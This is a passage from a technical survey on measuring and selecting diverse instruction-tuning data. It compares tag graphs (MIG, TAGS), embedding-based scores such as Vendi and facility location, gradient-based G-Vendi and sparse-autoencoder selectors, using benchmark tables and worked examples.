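| Full pool | 53.59 | not reported | 57.74 |
| Random 50,000 | 51.81 | 48.51 | 57.32 |
| InsTag | 51.17 | 49.88 | 58.48 |
| QDIT | 53.12 | 48.84 | 58.50 |
| MIG | 55.32 | 51.73 | 59.81 |

MIG scored highest on all three models, between 1.3 and 2.2 points above the next-best selector. Its lead fell to 0.41 points on OpenHermes 2.5, a pool of about a million examples, and to 0.99 points on a mix of WizardLM, UltraChat and ShareGPT. On both, training on the full pool worked better than training on any selected subset.

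The links between tags seem to matter. Setting $\alpha = 0$, which switches off MIG's spreading along these links, lowered the Llama model's average from 55.32 to 52.56. That drop is larger than MIG's lead over QDIT on this model.

However, Chen and colleagues chose the number of tags (4,531), the similarity threshold and $\alpha$ by their scores on these same benchmarks. The headline result uses the best-scoring value of each, and the nearest alternative settings scored 0.4 to 1.2 points lower. This tuning probably explains some of the lead over QDIT, but not all of it, since every setting they report with spreading switched on scored above QDIT.

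Other researchers have found smaller advantages for MIG. Cui and colleagues reran the comparison with their own training setup, and MIG fell behind QDIT on Llama-3.1-8B (50.79 against 51.56) but led it by 0.2 to 0.9 points on four other models. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 10,000 examples from each of three smaller pools. MIG was level with random selection in one of six settings and 0.7 to 3.9 points ahead in the other five.

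### TAGS: more specific tags

A graph can only relate the tags it contains, and a tag such as *math* does not distinguish matrix decomposition from linear equations. The TAGS researchers therefore trained a new tagger.

OpenAI's o4-mini served as both tagger and checker. The tagger read an instruction and its response, then listed up to five specific pieces of knowledge involved. For a request to find the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60, the prompt's sample answer is *Greatest Common Divisor*, *Prime Factorization* and *Euclidean Algorithm*. The checker looked for tags that were wrong, missing, too broad or too narrow, and sent the list back with a reason. The tags were final after at most three rounds. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 53,000 examples tagged this way, including 3,000 especially complicated ones.

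To compare taggers, they had GPT-4.1 judge tags for 100 examples against reference tags.

| Tagger | Reference tags covered | Tags that match a reference tag | Tags that are specific enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsTag's | 45% | 25% | 13% |
| TAGS, no checker | 74% | 78% | 63% |
| TAGS, with checker | 76% | 82% | 78% |

The checker mainly made the tags more specific. The 25 percent for InsTag's tagger is not comparable with the 96 percent precision that Lu and colleagues reported, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to reject any tag much broader than the reference, even if the tag was correct.

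### From leaves to ancestors

Specific tags make the similarity problem worse, because there are many more ways to name nearly the same thing. TAGS tagged about 7 million examples from public datasets and built a tree of tags from the bottom up. It grouped the tags by their embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A language model then named each group, merged duplicate groups, moved misplaced tags and revised the names. The process was repeated on the named groups until the tree had ten levels. A model judge accepted 96 percent of 200 sampled links between a tag and its parent, and 98 percent of 50 group names.

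To place an example in the tree, TAGS matches each of its tags to the leaf with the closest meaning. The example then counts towards those leaves and towards every node above them. If $h_x(v)$ is the number of the example's leaves at or below node $v$, the example adds $s_x h_x(v)$ to that node, where

$$s_x = \beta\, q_x + (1-\beta)\, c_x.$$

The scores $q_x$ and $c_x$ are DEITA's ratings of quality and complexity, and $\beta$ is the weight on quality, normally 0.8. As in MIG, some of each node's information spreads along the links. Here the links join parents and children, and all have the same strength. The score of a subset again sums a concave function, $\varphi(z)=z^{0.85}$, over all nodes, and greedy selection uses the same shortcut.

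Suppose *C++* and *Rust* are leaves under *software development*, and *information retrieval* is on a different branch. After a C++ example is selected, a Rust example adds information to an empty leaf and to a parent that already holds some. An information retrieval example of the same quality gains more because both its leaf and its parent are empty. The tree encodes a judgement of disparity at several levels, but nodes near the top receive information from almost every example, so they do little to distinguish candidates.

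Bilmes and Bai had earlier proposed deep submodular functions, which use a hierarchy of concepts differently by applying a concave function at each level to the results of the level below. Once further C++ examples add little to the term for *C++*, they would also add little to the term for *software development*. In TAGS, ten C++ examples add as much to the *software development* term as ten examples on ten different languages, if their scores are equal. Only the terms for the leaves reward the wider spread. Bilmes and Bai proved that the nested form can express preferences that a single layer of concave functions can't, but neither MIG nor TAGS uses it.

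### Steering a subset towards a target

A developer may want a subset that suits a particular domain instead of one that covers everything. For this, TAGS takes a target distribution $R$, which gives the desired share of each leaf, and compares it with the shares $P_S$ in the subset. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_{v} R(v) \log \frac{R(v)}{P_S(v)}.$$

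It is zero if the shares agree and grows as the subset neglects leaves that the target asks for. At each step TAGS selects the example with the largest value of

$$\Delta(x \mid S) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(R \,\|\, P_{S \cup \{x\}}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the target. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary TAGS.

For instance, suppose the target is half sorting and half poetry, and the subset holds three sorting exercises and one poem. Adding a second poem lowers the divergence from 0.14 to 0.02, while adding a fourth sorting exercise raises it to 0.22. With $\lambda = 5$, the value used in the experiments, the poem has an advantage of about 1.0 before the gains are counted. The formula needs some adjustment in practice, because the divergence is infinite until the subset has an example for every leaf in the target, and most leaves have none at the start.

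The TAGS researchers derived targets from three benchmarks and selected 10,000 examples from Tulu 3. Compared with ordinary TAGS at the same budget, accuracy rose from 91.2 to 93.9 percent on ARC and from 85.7 to 89.7 percent on GSM8K. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it rose from 30.3 to 31.8 percent, a gain of three questions.

These gains show that the tree can steer a subset towards particular topics, but they aren't evidence of a better model in general, because the selection used information about which topics the tests cover. On GSM8K, ordinary TAGS with 50,000 examples scored even higher, at 91.5 percent.

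### Is it the tree or the quality score?

For the main comparison, the TAGS researchers used the same pool, budget and nine benchmarks as Chen and colleagues, with Qwen3 models of three sizes. They took the subsets chosen by competing selectors from Chen and colleagues' public release. One of these selectors, IFD, ranks examples by how little the instruction helps a model predict the response, and doesn't measure diversity.

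| Training data | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 60.40 | not reported | not reported |
| Random 50,000 | 60.16 | 58.03 | 47.70 |
| InsTag | 60.50 | 58.23 | 47.78 |
| IFD | 62.07 | 59.02 | 45.77 |
| MIG | 61.46 | 59.88 | 49.46 |
| TAGS | 63.93 | 60.85 | 51.05 |

TAGS scored highest at every size, by 1.0 to 1.9 points. *From Tags to Trees* mostly reports relative gains, so its 5.84 percent improvement over the full pool is 3.5 points. On the 8B model, MIG scored lower than IFD, so considering diversity did not guarantee a better subset.

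The ablations on the 8B model suggest that the tree contributed little. When the new tags were organised in a graph like MIG's instead, the average was 63.52, which is 0.41 points lower. Scores on the tests with checkable answers hardly changed (80.05 without the tree, 80.08 with it). Among the judged tests, AlpacaEval and WildBench scores were slightly better without the tree, so the improvement in that group came entirely from MT-Bench, which has 80 questions. Cui and colleagues trained several models three times each on MIG's subset and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 points in the overall average, so a difference of 0.41 between two single runs could easily be noise.

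Changing the example score had a far larger effect. In the next table, only the weight on quality varies, while the tags and the tree stay the same.

| Weight on quality ($\beta$) | Average |
|---|---|
| 0 (complexity only) | 58.91 |
| 0.5 | 62.64 |
| 0.8 (main setting) | 63.93 |
| 1 (quality only) | 64.41 |

With complexity as the only score, TAGS did worse than random selection, even though it used the same specific tags and tree. Scoring by quality alone instead added 5.5 points, more than ten times the effect of removing the tree, and gave the best average. The TAGS researchers preferred a weight of 0.8 because it did best on harder reasoning and open-ended tests. However, its lead over quality alone was only 0.10 points on BBH and 0.04 on MMLU.

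This also complicates the case for specific tags. The researchers credit the new tagger with the gain from MIG's 61.46 to 63.52 for TAGS without the tree. But the two methods also score examples differently, since MIG uses DEITA's combined score, which gives complexity a larger role. With equal weights on quality and complexity, which is probably the fairer comparison, TAGS beat MIG by 1.2 points using both the new tags and the tree. Some of the 2.1 points credited to the tagger may therefore come from the heavier weight on quality.

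The ablations don't include a subset chosen by quality score alone, without tags, which would be the most informative comparison. Cui and colleagues ran this comparison for their own selector, which uses sparse autoencoder features instead of tags. On Qwen3-4B, with the mix of example lengths held fixed, random selection averaged 56.64, quality alone 58.14 and the full method 58.86. Quality alone therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain over random selection. Their selector also arranges its features in a hierarchy, and the links between levels added only about 0.2 points.

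## Measuring diversity by distances between embeddings

A diversity score based on embeddings is a formula applied to the vectors that an encoder model computes (the embeddings), and it doesn't use tags. Su and colleagues collected 21 such formulas. Researchers name them inconsistently, so the sum of all pairwise distances has three names, and one of these, Remote-Clique, can also mean the average distance.

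Most of the formulas start from the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$, the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of examples $i$ and $j$. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine distance is $d_{ij} = 1 - s_{ij}$.

### Average and nearest-neighbour distance

For a subset of $n$ examples, the average pairwise distance is

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}.$$

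The sum of pairwise distances omits the factor in front, so it ranks subsets of equal size in the same order.

Average pairwise distance is the most popular measure, but Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that it becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. Suppose a large dataset consists of $m$ equally large groups, where texts in the same group are identical and texts from different groups are at distance 1. The average distance is then about $1 - 1/m$. Going from 2 groups to 4 raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, while going from 100 to 200 raises it only from 0.990 to 0.995.

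The nearest-neighbour distance averages only the distance from each example to the closest other one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j \neq i} d_{ij}.$$

The score is higher for subsets without near-duplicates, but near-duplicates can lower it too much. If every example has one exact copy, the score is zero, even if the dataset holds thousands of different texts.

### The Vendi score and the log-determinant

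Friedman and Dieng wanted a score that behaves like the effective number of categories but needs no categories. They arrange the similarities in an $n \times n$ matrix, divide it by $n$ and compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the dataset that lies along one independent direction. The eigenvalues are never negative and sum to 1, so they can take the place of the category shares in the entropy formula:

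$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is 1 if all examples are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. In the example with $m$ groups, it equals $m$. The score is lower when groups are uneven in size. A dataset with 90 copies of one text and 10 of an unrelated text scores 1.38, while an even split scores 2. Two sorting exercises with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.22 effective examples, and a sorting exercise and a poem with a similarity of 0.1 count as 1.99.

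Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, generalise the score with an order $q$:

$$\text{Vendi}_q = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{1-q}\log\sum_{i}\lambda_i^{\,q}\Big).$$

The original score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. Small orders give more weight to rare items, and Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. This order is the most sensitive to duplicates because a large group of copies produces one large eigenvalue.

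The log-determinant uses the same similarity matrix $S$:

$$\log\det(S + \epsilon I).$$

Without the small constant $\epsilon$, the determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. This volume is smaller when the embeddings are similar, and it is zero if the dataset contains an exact duplicate. It is also zero whenever there are more examples than embedding dimensions, which is why Su and colleagues add $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. With 10,000 examples and 384 dimensions, at least 9,616 of the matrix's eigenvalues then equal $\epsilon$, regardless of the texts.

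### Facility location and cluster entropy

The scores so far look only at the chosen subset. Facility location measures how well a subset $A$ represents the whole pool $V$:

$$F(A) = \sum_{v \in V}\max_{a \in A} s(a, v).$$

Facility location adds up the similarity between each pool example and the chosen example most similar to it. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, print a version that sums the smallest distances, so better coverage would give a lower score. But they treat higher scores as more diverse, so they presumably computed the version with similarities.

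If no similarity is negative, facility location meets the conditions of the 1978 guarantee for greedy selection. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) use it as the diversity part of their selector QDIT in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*. A plain greedy search is slow because each step compares every candidate with every pool example. Because of diminishing returns, a candidate's gain never increases as more examples are selected, so the search can skip any candidate whose earlier gain is below the best gain found in the current step. With this shortcut, random subsampling and parallel processing, QDIT could select from millions of examples within a few hours.

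Bukharin and colleagues also checked the measure without embeddings. They selected 3,000 Alpaca instructions and extracted the main verb and its object from each, such as "write" and "story". Selection by facility location gave more distinct verb-object pairs than random selection.

Cluster entropy also refers to the pool. It divides the pool into $K$ clusters with k-means and measures how evenly the subset fills them:

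$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the subset in cluster $k$. It rewards balance across clusters but ignores how far apart they are and how much the examples within one cluster differ. The number of clusters is the user's choice.

### Two measures, two subsets

The invented distances for the six-instruction pool give these similarities:

| | Java | Poem | Summary | Quadratic | Quadratic for a child |
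|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Java | | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Poem | | | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Summary | | | | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic | | | | | 0.8 |

Suppose the budget is only two, and we select the Python sort and the quadratic for a child. Each has similarity 1 to itself. The highest similarity to either one is 0.9 for the Java sort, 0.8 for the plain quadratic, 0.4 for the summary and 0.3 for the poem, so facility location is the sum, 4.4. The table compares this pair with two others.

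| Subset | Average distance | Facility location |
|---|---|---|
| Python sort, poem | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Poem, plain quadratic | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Python sort, quadratic for a child | 0.7 | 4.4 |

No pair has an average distance above 0.9 or a facility location above 4.4, so the two measures rank different subsets highest. Including the poem raises the average distance because it is unlike almost everything else. But the poem represents little besides itself, while each sort and each quadratic represents both itself and a near-copy.

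Facility location therefore gives more weight to kinds of examples that are repeated in the pool. Adding ten more sorting exercises to the pool would increase the value of selecting one. This makes sense if the repetition reflects what users ask for, but less sense if a generator overproduced one kind of task.

### Selectors based on distance

K-Center-Greedy, also known as farthest-point selection, starts with a random example and repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest selected example. Suppose it starts with the Python sort in the toy pool. It first adds the poem, which is farthest away at 0.9. It then adds the quadratic for a child, which is 0.7 from its nearest selected example, compared with 0.6 for the plain quadratic, 0.5 for the summary and 0.1 for the Java sort. The method is very good at avoiding near-duplicates, but it also tends to select outliers, including garbled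 text.

DEITA, the selector by Liu and colleagues, uses a threshold instead. It sorts the pool by quality times complexity, then accepts each example in turn if its similarity to the nearest accepted one is below 0.9. The paper calls this quantity a distance, but that rule would accept exact duplicates, so it must be a similarity. In the toy pool, this filter would reject only one of the two sorts. Bukharin and colleagues remark that such filters are closer to removing duplicates than to increasing diversity.

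Liu and colleagues tested the filter separately, on examples of similar quality and complexity. The model trained on the examples it selected from their stronger pool scored 6.17 on MT-Bench, only 0.07 points more than the model trained on examples selected by the rule that requires a new tag. GPT-4's repeated gradings of a single model can differ by more than that.

A third approach clusters the pool with k-means and randomly draws the same number of examples from each cluster. This raises cluster entropy almost by definition.

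Yang and colleagues applied all of these selectors to about 396,000 examples from ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM, without any quality scores. Each subset had 10,000 examples, and the embeddings came from Llama-3-8B. They also tried a naive rule that picks the examples with the largest total distance to all others. The table shows the subsets' scores.

| Selection rule | Average distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Cluster entropy (bits) | Facility location (× 10⁵) |
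|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.634 | 0.606 | 9.80 | 2.99 |
| Largest total distance | 0.789 | 0.407 | 6.52 | 2.14 |
| K-Center-Greedy | 0.746 | 0.864 | 9.30 | 2.73 |
| DEITA's filter | 0.703 | 0.799 | 9.45 | 2.86 |
| Equal sampling, 1,000 clusters | 0.646 | 0.615 | 9.87 | 2.99 |
| Greedy facility location | 0.629 | 0.602 | 9.77 | 2.99 |
| 5,000 random examples, each twice | 0.634 | 0.001 | 9.72 | 2.97 |

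The two distance columns apparently use different distance functions, since a nearest neighbour can't be farther away than the average example. Distances are therefore comparable only within a column.

The naive rule produced the highest average distance and, apart from the duplicated set, the lowest nearest-neighbour distance. It presumably selected a few clumps of unusual examples that are far from the rest of the pool but close to one another. Its cluster entropy is equivalent to an even spread over about 92 clusters, compared with about 890 for random selection.

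K-Center-Greedy looks much more diverse than random selection when measured by average or nearest-neighbour distance, but less diverse when measured by cluster entropy or facility location. Half of the duplicated set is redundant, which average distance doesn't reflect at all, while nearest-neighbour distance falls almost to zero.

Facility location scores barely differ among the better subsets. Maximising facility location directly gave the same score, to three digits, as random selection, probably because 10,000 random examples already cover the dense parts of this pool. Small differences may also be unreliable. With embeddings from Qwen-2.5-7B, 5,000 examples repeated twice scored slightly above 10,000 distinct ones (3.57 against 3.54), although adding distinct examples to a subset can never lower its score.

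Yang and colleagues responded with a measure of their own, NovelSum, which gives more weight to close neighbours and stretches distances in dense regions.

### The EmbDivBench benchmark

Su and colleagues built a benchmark, EmbDivBench, to test the measures on datasets of known diversity. It uses sequences of five datasets of 10,000 items each, in which only one of Stirling's components increases. A measure's score is the rank correlation between its ordering of the five datasets and the correct one, averaged over five random versions of each sequence. The score is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse.

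For real text they used Wikipedia sentences. The categories are topics such as anthropology, which belong to broader domains such as the humanities.

| Component | What increases | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | number of topics, from 10 to 50 | 10 domains, equally full topics |
| Balance | evenness, from one topic with half the sentences to equal shares | 50 topics, 10 domains |
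| Disparity | number of domains, from 10 to 50 | 50 equally full topics |

A second set of sequences has the same structure but consists of random points scattered around chosen centres instead of text. It shows how the formulas behave without an encoder.

On the simulated points, six measures, including average distance, the Vendi score and the log-determinant, had correlations of at least 0.9 on all three components, with little variation between versions. On Wikipedia sentences, none of the 21 measures did. Graph entropy had the highest average correlation over the three components, at 0.88. Cluster inertia, the sum of squared distances from each example to the centre of its cluster, averaged 0.85, nearest-neighbour distance 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77. For average distance, the correlation was roughly half what it was on the simulated points.

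Graph entropy turns each example's distances to all others into shares and adds up the entropies of these shares:

$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_{ij}\log f_{ij}, \qquad f_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_k d_{ik}}.$$

It is highest when every example is about equally far from all the others. Halving every distance leaves the shares unchanged, so a set of evenly spaced near-paraphrases scores as high as a set of evenly spaced unrelated texts. The benchmark doesn't test for this problem.

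Every measure that tracked one component well also responded to at least one other, so a higher score doesn't show whether a dataset has more topics, examples spread more evenly across topics, or topics that are further apart.

Disparity was the hardest component to measure on both kinds of data. The log-determinant ordered the simulated disparity sequences perfectly but reached only 0.24 on the Wikipedia ones. Part of the problem is that the number of domains is an imperfect stand-in for distance. Su and colleagues note that "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" belong to different domains but are close in meaning. They also chose the topics within each domain to be far apart, so even the low-disparity datasets contain fairly distinct topics.

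Imperfect labels can't explain the difficulty on the simulated points, though. A simulated point's nearest neighbour almost always belongs to the same category, so moving the categories apart hardly changes the nearest-neighbour distance. Other measures that depend on local structure probably have the same weakness.

Su and colleagues advise against average distance and recommend different measures for different purposes:

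- For variety, they suggest nearest-neighbour distance or the total length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the examples.
- For balance, they suggest graph entropy.
- For disparity, they again suggest the spanning tree, but only as the best of a weak field. Its correlation averaged 0.70 over three encoders, against 0.61 for graph entropy.

If no component matters more than the others, they recommend graph entropy first and the Vendi score second. The Vendi score is much faster to compute. On 10,000 sentences, it took 3 percent as long as average distance, while graph entropy took 13 percent longer than average distance.

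These recommendations may not carry over fully to instruction data. The benchmark uses single sentences from Wikipedia, whereas an instruction with its response can run to several pages. The 21 measures do not include facility location. Ordering Wikipedia topics correctly also does not show that a measure can select better training data.

### What an embedding leaves out

All these formulas depend on how the encoder represents similarity. When Su and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test with an encoder trained to recognise writing style, the measures no longer tracked differences in topic. A cluster in an embedding space may therefore contain texts that share a subject, a tone, a format or a language, and the score cannot be used to tell which.

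Results can differ even between encoders designed for the same purpose. Average distance was weak on both variety and balance with MiniLM, the small encoder in the main test. With Qwen3's encoder it was reasonable on both, and with E5-Mistral it was strong on balance but weak on variety.

Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in instruction data. They took random samples from five datasets and computed the average distance with two encoders.

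| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 0.656 | 0.285 |
| UltraChat | 0.622 | 0.200 |
| Alpaca | 0.605 | 0.189 |
| Dolly | 0.603 | 0.221 |
| WizardLM | 0.578 | 0.211 |

ShareGPT ranks first with either encoder, but UltraChat drops from second to fourth and WizardLM rises from last to third. All of Qwen's distances are also much smaller, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which encoder produced it.

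The same goes for thresholds. In their version of DEITA's filter, Yang and colleagues required a minimum distance of 0.3 with Llama's embeddings but only 0.1 with Qwen's. Liu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.8 to 0.9 with two encoders. Their results were stable with embeddings from the model they were about to tune, but got much worse at some thresholds with E5, a dedicated text encoder. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's own embeddings reflect something about its later training. A simpler possibility is that similarities are distributed differently in the two embedding spaces, so the same threshold removes different amounts of data.

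Length is another confounder. Yang and colleagues noticed that short examples were often of low quality and tended to be outliers in the embedding space, so a distance-based selector would be likely to select them. They removed examples of fewer than 256 tokens (word pieces) before selection. They also computed each embedding from at most the first 256 tokens, so two long examples that differ only after that point get identical embeddings.

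Bukharin and colleagues embedded only the instructions, so two examples with the same instruction have zero distance between them, even if one response is correct and the other is incorrect. Yang and colleagues argue that in mathematics and code, texts that are close in meaning can still teach different things. For example, two equations that differ in one sign may need entirely different solutions.

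### Gradients instead of embeddings

One way around the encoder is to compare examples by their effect on a model in training. The gradient of an example's loss shows how training on it would change each of the model's parameters. If $\ell(z)$ is the loss on example $z$, a small training step on $z$ lowers the loss on another example $z'$ by an amount roughly proportional to

$$\nabla \ell(z) \cdot \nabla \ell(z').$$

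Two examples with similar gradients therefore change the model in nearly the same way, even if their wording is very different. Peiqi Wang and colleagues had already applied the log-determinant to gradients of instruction data in 2024, but their method requires some fine-tuning first.

In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) skip that step. Their measure, G-Vendi, uses gradients from a small model, with half a billion parameters, that has already been instruction-tuned. They scale each gradient to length 1, so that examples with large gradients don't dominate, and compress it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves dot products. G-Vendi is the Vendi score of these compressed gradients, with dot products as similarities.

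To compare this with an ordinary Vendi score, Jung and colleagues generated two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems. A language model wrote each problem from a few sample problems and a persona, such as a nurse or a chess player. One set drew from a pool of many sample problems and few personas, and the other did the reverse. The scores below are for subsets of 10,000 problems.

| | DiverseReason | DiversePersona |
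|---|---|---|
| Sample problems | 10,000 | 100 |
| Personas | 100 | 10,000 |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 | 51.9 |

The set with more personas is more diverse when measured by embeddings, because its problems cover more subjects, but gradients give a higher diversity score to the set with more kinds of reasoning. Models trained on that set also did much better on unseen benchmarks. For subsets of 50,000, the embedding scores were nearly equal (30.8 and 31.2). The contrast between the sets is extreme, since one was derived from only 100 sample problems, and counting each set's sample problems would have given the same answer as G-Vendi.

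G-Vendi also depends moderately on the model used to compute it. Across subsets of 10,000 problems, scores from a Llama model with one billion parameters had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the original scores. The correlation was 0.81 when the scores came from the original small model without instruction tuning.

Jung and colleagues used the idea to generate data. They clustered the existing examples by gradient, had a language model write new ones, and kept only those that fell into the half of the clusters with the fewest examples. Models trained on this data were still improving beyond 100,000 examples, while those trained on data from ordinary or persona-guided generation stopped improving somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000.

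Jung and colleagues warn against using G-Vendi to compare datasets from different sources, because it tracks performance only when data quality is held constant. This is likely because a wrong answer moves the parameters in an unusual direction, so errors can make a dataset look more diverse.

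## Measuring diversity with sparse autoencoder features

The distance between two embeddings measures how similar two texts are but does not show what they have in common. Tags name what texts share, but a language model has to write them, and it often words the same intention in several ways. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also produces a list of properties for each text, but it computes the list from a model's internal vectors, without a prompt.

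In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) at Meta used such lists to select instruction data. They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who proposed NovelSum.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Llama-3.1-8B keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, for each token in a text. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector accumulates the information the model has computed about the token and its context.

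The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts correspond to overlapping directions and each number contributes to many of them. Single neurons have the same problem. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* reports that comparing raw neuron activations makes unrelated examples look similar, and uses SAE features instead to find training data for a particular task.

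An SAE is a small network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list. With $h$ for the vector, a TopK SAE computes

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The remaining scores are the features' activations. The decoder has a direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results to get $\hat{h}$, an approximation of the original vector $h$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, and needs no labels.

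For instance, suppose the vector has only two numbers and the SAE has four features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The encoder uses the same directions, without the constants $b$, and $k = 1$. For the vector (3, 3), the scores are 3, 3, 4.2 and 0.6. TopK keeps only the third, and the decoder returns 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (2.52, 3.36), with a loss of 0.36. The vector (3, 4) lies along the third direction, so its loss is zero. Over many texts, training therefore favours directions that occur often in the data.

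Older SAEs keep every positive score, a rule known as ReLU, rather than a fixed number $k$ of scores. Their training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most activations to zero.

Training a sparse autoencoder produces features without descriptions. Researchers usually prompt a language model to describe a feature from texts that activate it strongly, then test whether the description predicts where else the feature is active. A data selection method can skip this step because it only checks which features two examples share.

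### From activations to a set of features

Yang and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 131,072 features, 32 for each dimension of the residual stream, on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted a feature as active only if its activation exceeded 10. If $z_j(t)$ is the activation of feature $j$ at token $t$, an example $x$ becomes the set

$$A(x) = \{\, j : z_j(t) > 10 \text{ for some token } t \text{ in } x \,\}.$$

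This discards the activation's strength, frequency and location. An essay about sorting algorithms and a story that mentions sorting once can contain the same feature.

Yang and colleagues tried several thresholds. Accuracy on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, tended to rise with the threshold, and 10 generally gave the best scores. But IFEval is also their main test, so the headline results may be slightly inflated.

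### SAE-GreedSelect and SAE-SimScale

Both of their selectors go through the pool from the longest instruction to the shortest and keep a record $R$ of the features selected so far. They differ in when they accept an example:

- SAE-GreedSelect accepts it if it has at least one feature that is not yet in the record.
- SAE-SimScale accepts it if its overlap with the record is small enough. As printed, the overlap is $|A(x) \cap R| / |R|$.

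GreedSelect resembles InsTag's complexity-first sampling, with features in place of tags and length in place of the number of tags.

To try both rules on the six-instruction pool, suppose the SAE has one feature for each of the ten categories used as tags earlier.

| Instruction, longest first | Active features |
|---|---|
| 6. Quadratic for a child | quadratic equations, step-by-step explanation, writing for children |
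| 5. Quadratic | quadratic equations |
| 3. Poem | poetry, autumn |
| 4. Summary | summarising, news |
| 1. Python sort | sorting, Python |
| 2. Java sort | sorting, Java |

Limited to three instructions, GreedSelect selects the quadratic for a child, skips the plain quadratic because it adds no new features, and selects the poem and the summary. These three cover seven features, the most that any three instructions can cover.

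Suppose SimScale's overlap limit is 0.8. SimScale also starts with the quadratic for a child, which puts three features in the record. The plain quadratic shares one of these, so its overlap is 0.33 and SimScale accepts it. The poem shares none, so SimScale accepts it too, which fills the budget. The subset covers only five features, and one of its examples is entirely redundant.

### The similarity rule as printed

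The plain quadratic was selected because the overlap was divided by the number of features in the record. All of the quadratic's features were already in the record, but they made up only a third of it. Dividing by the number of features in the candidate would have given an overlap of 1 and excluded it.

The problem gets worse as the subset grows. An example with $m$ active features can't share more than $m$ of them with the record, so its overlap is at most $m/|R|$. With a limit of 0.8 and examples of up to 400 features, SimScale couldn't reject any example, even an exact duplicate, once the record held more than 500 features. A record could reach that size after a few long examples, and from then on the selector would take instructions in order of length, longest first.

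The analysis above follows the printed algorithm. Yang and colleagues promised to release their SAEs, but there seems to be no public code for the selectors, and their results suggest that the experiments used a slightly different rule. Under the printed rule, SimScale should select almost the same subset as their baseline that picks the longest instructions. Yet with 1,000 Alpaca examples and Gemma-2-9B as the base model, SimScale scored 38.0 on IFEval and the baseline 32.3. A misprint in the denominator would explain this gap, though some of it could also be variation between training runs.

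### Results on IFEval

Yang and colleagues report four IFEval scores for each model. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response satisfies every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions satisfied. Each has a strict version, which checks the response as written, and a loose version, which first removes some formatting and introductory text. The figures below are all loose, instruction-level scores.

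In the main experiment they tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 examples from either Alpaca or a WizardLM pool of 70,000. With 3,000 WizardLM examples, GreedSelect scored 50.96, against 46.16 for InsTag and 52.04 for the full pool. (Their prose credits the 50.96 to SimScale, but in the table it belongs to GreedSelect.)

Of IFEval's 834 checkable instructions, the model trained on GreedSelect's selection followed 425, the one trained on InsTag's followed 385, and the one trained on the full pool followed 434. The nine-instruction difference between GreedSelect and the full pool is well within the noise of a test this size. GreedSelect's 40-instruction lead over InsTag is probably too large to be due to which instructions the test contains, but a second training run could still change it.

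The results on Alpaca are less favourable, because models trained on any of the subsets scored well below the model trained on all 52,000 examples. More data also didn't always help, as GreedSelect's score fell from 43.65 with 3,000 examples to 42.33 with 5,000.

Yang and colleagues leave InsTag out of the comparison at 5,000 Alpaca examples because, they say, it can't select that many. But InsTag's algorithm makes further passes through the pool until it has selected the requested number, and their appendix lists InsTag scores for 5,000 Alpaca examples on other benchmarks.

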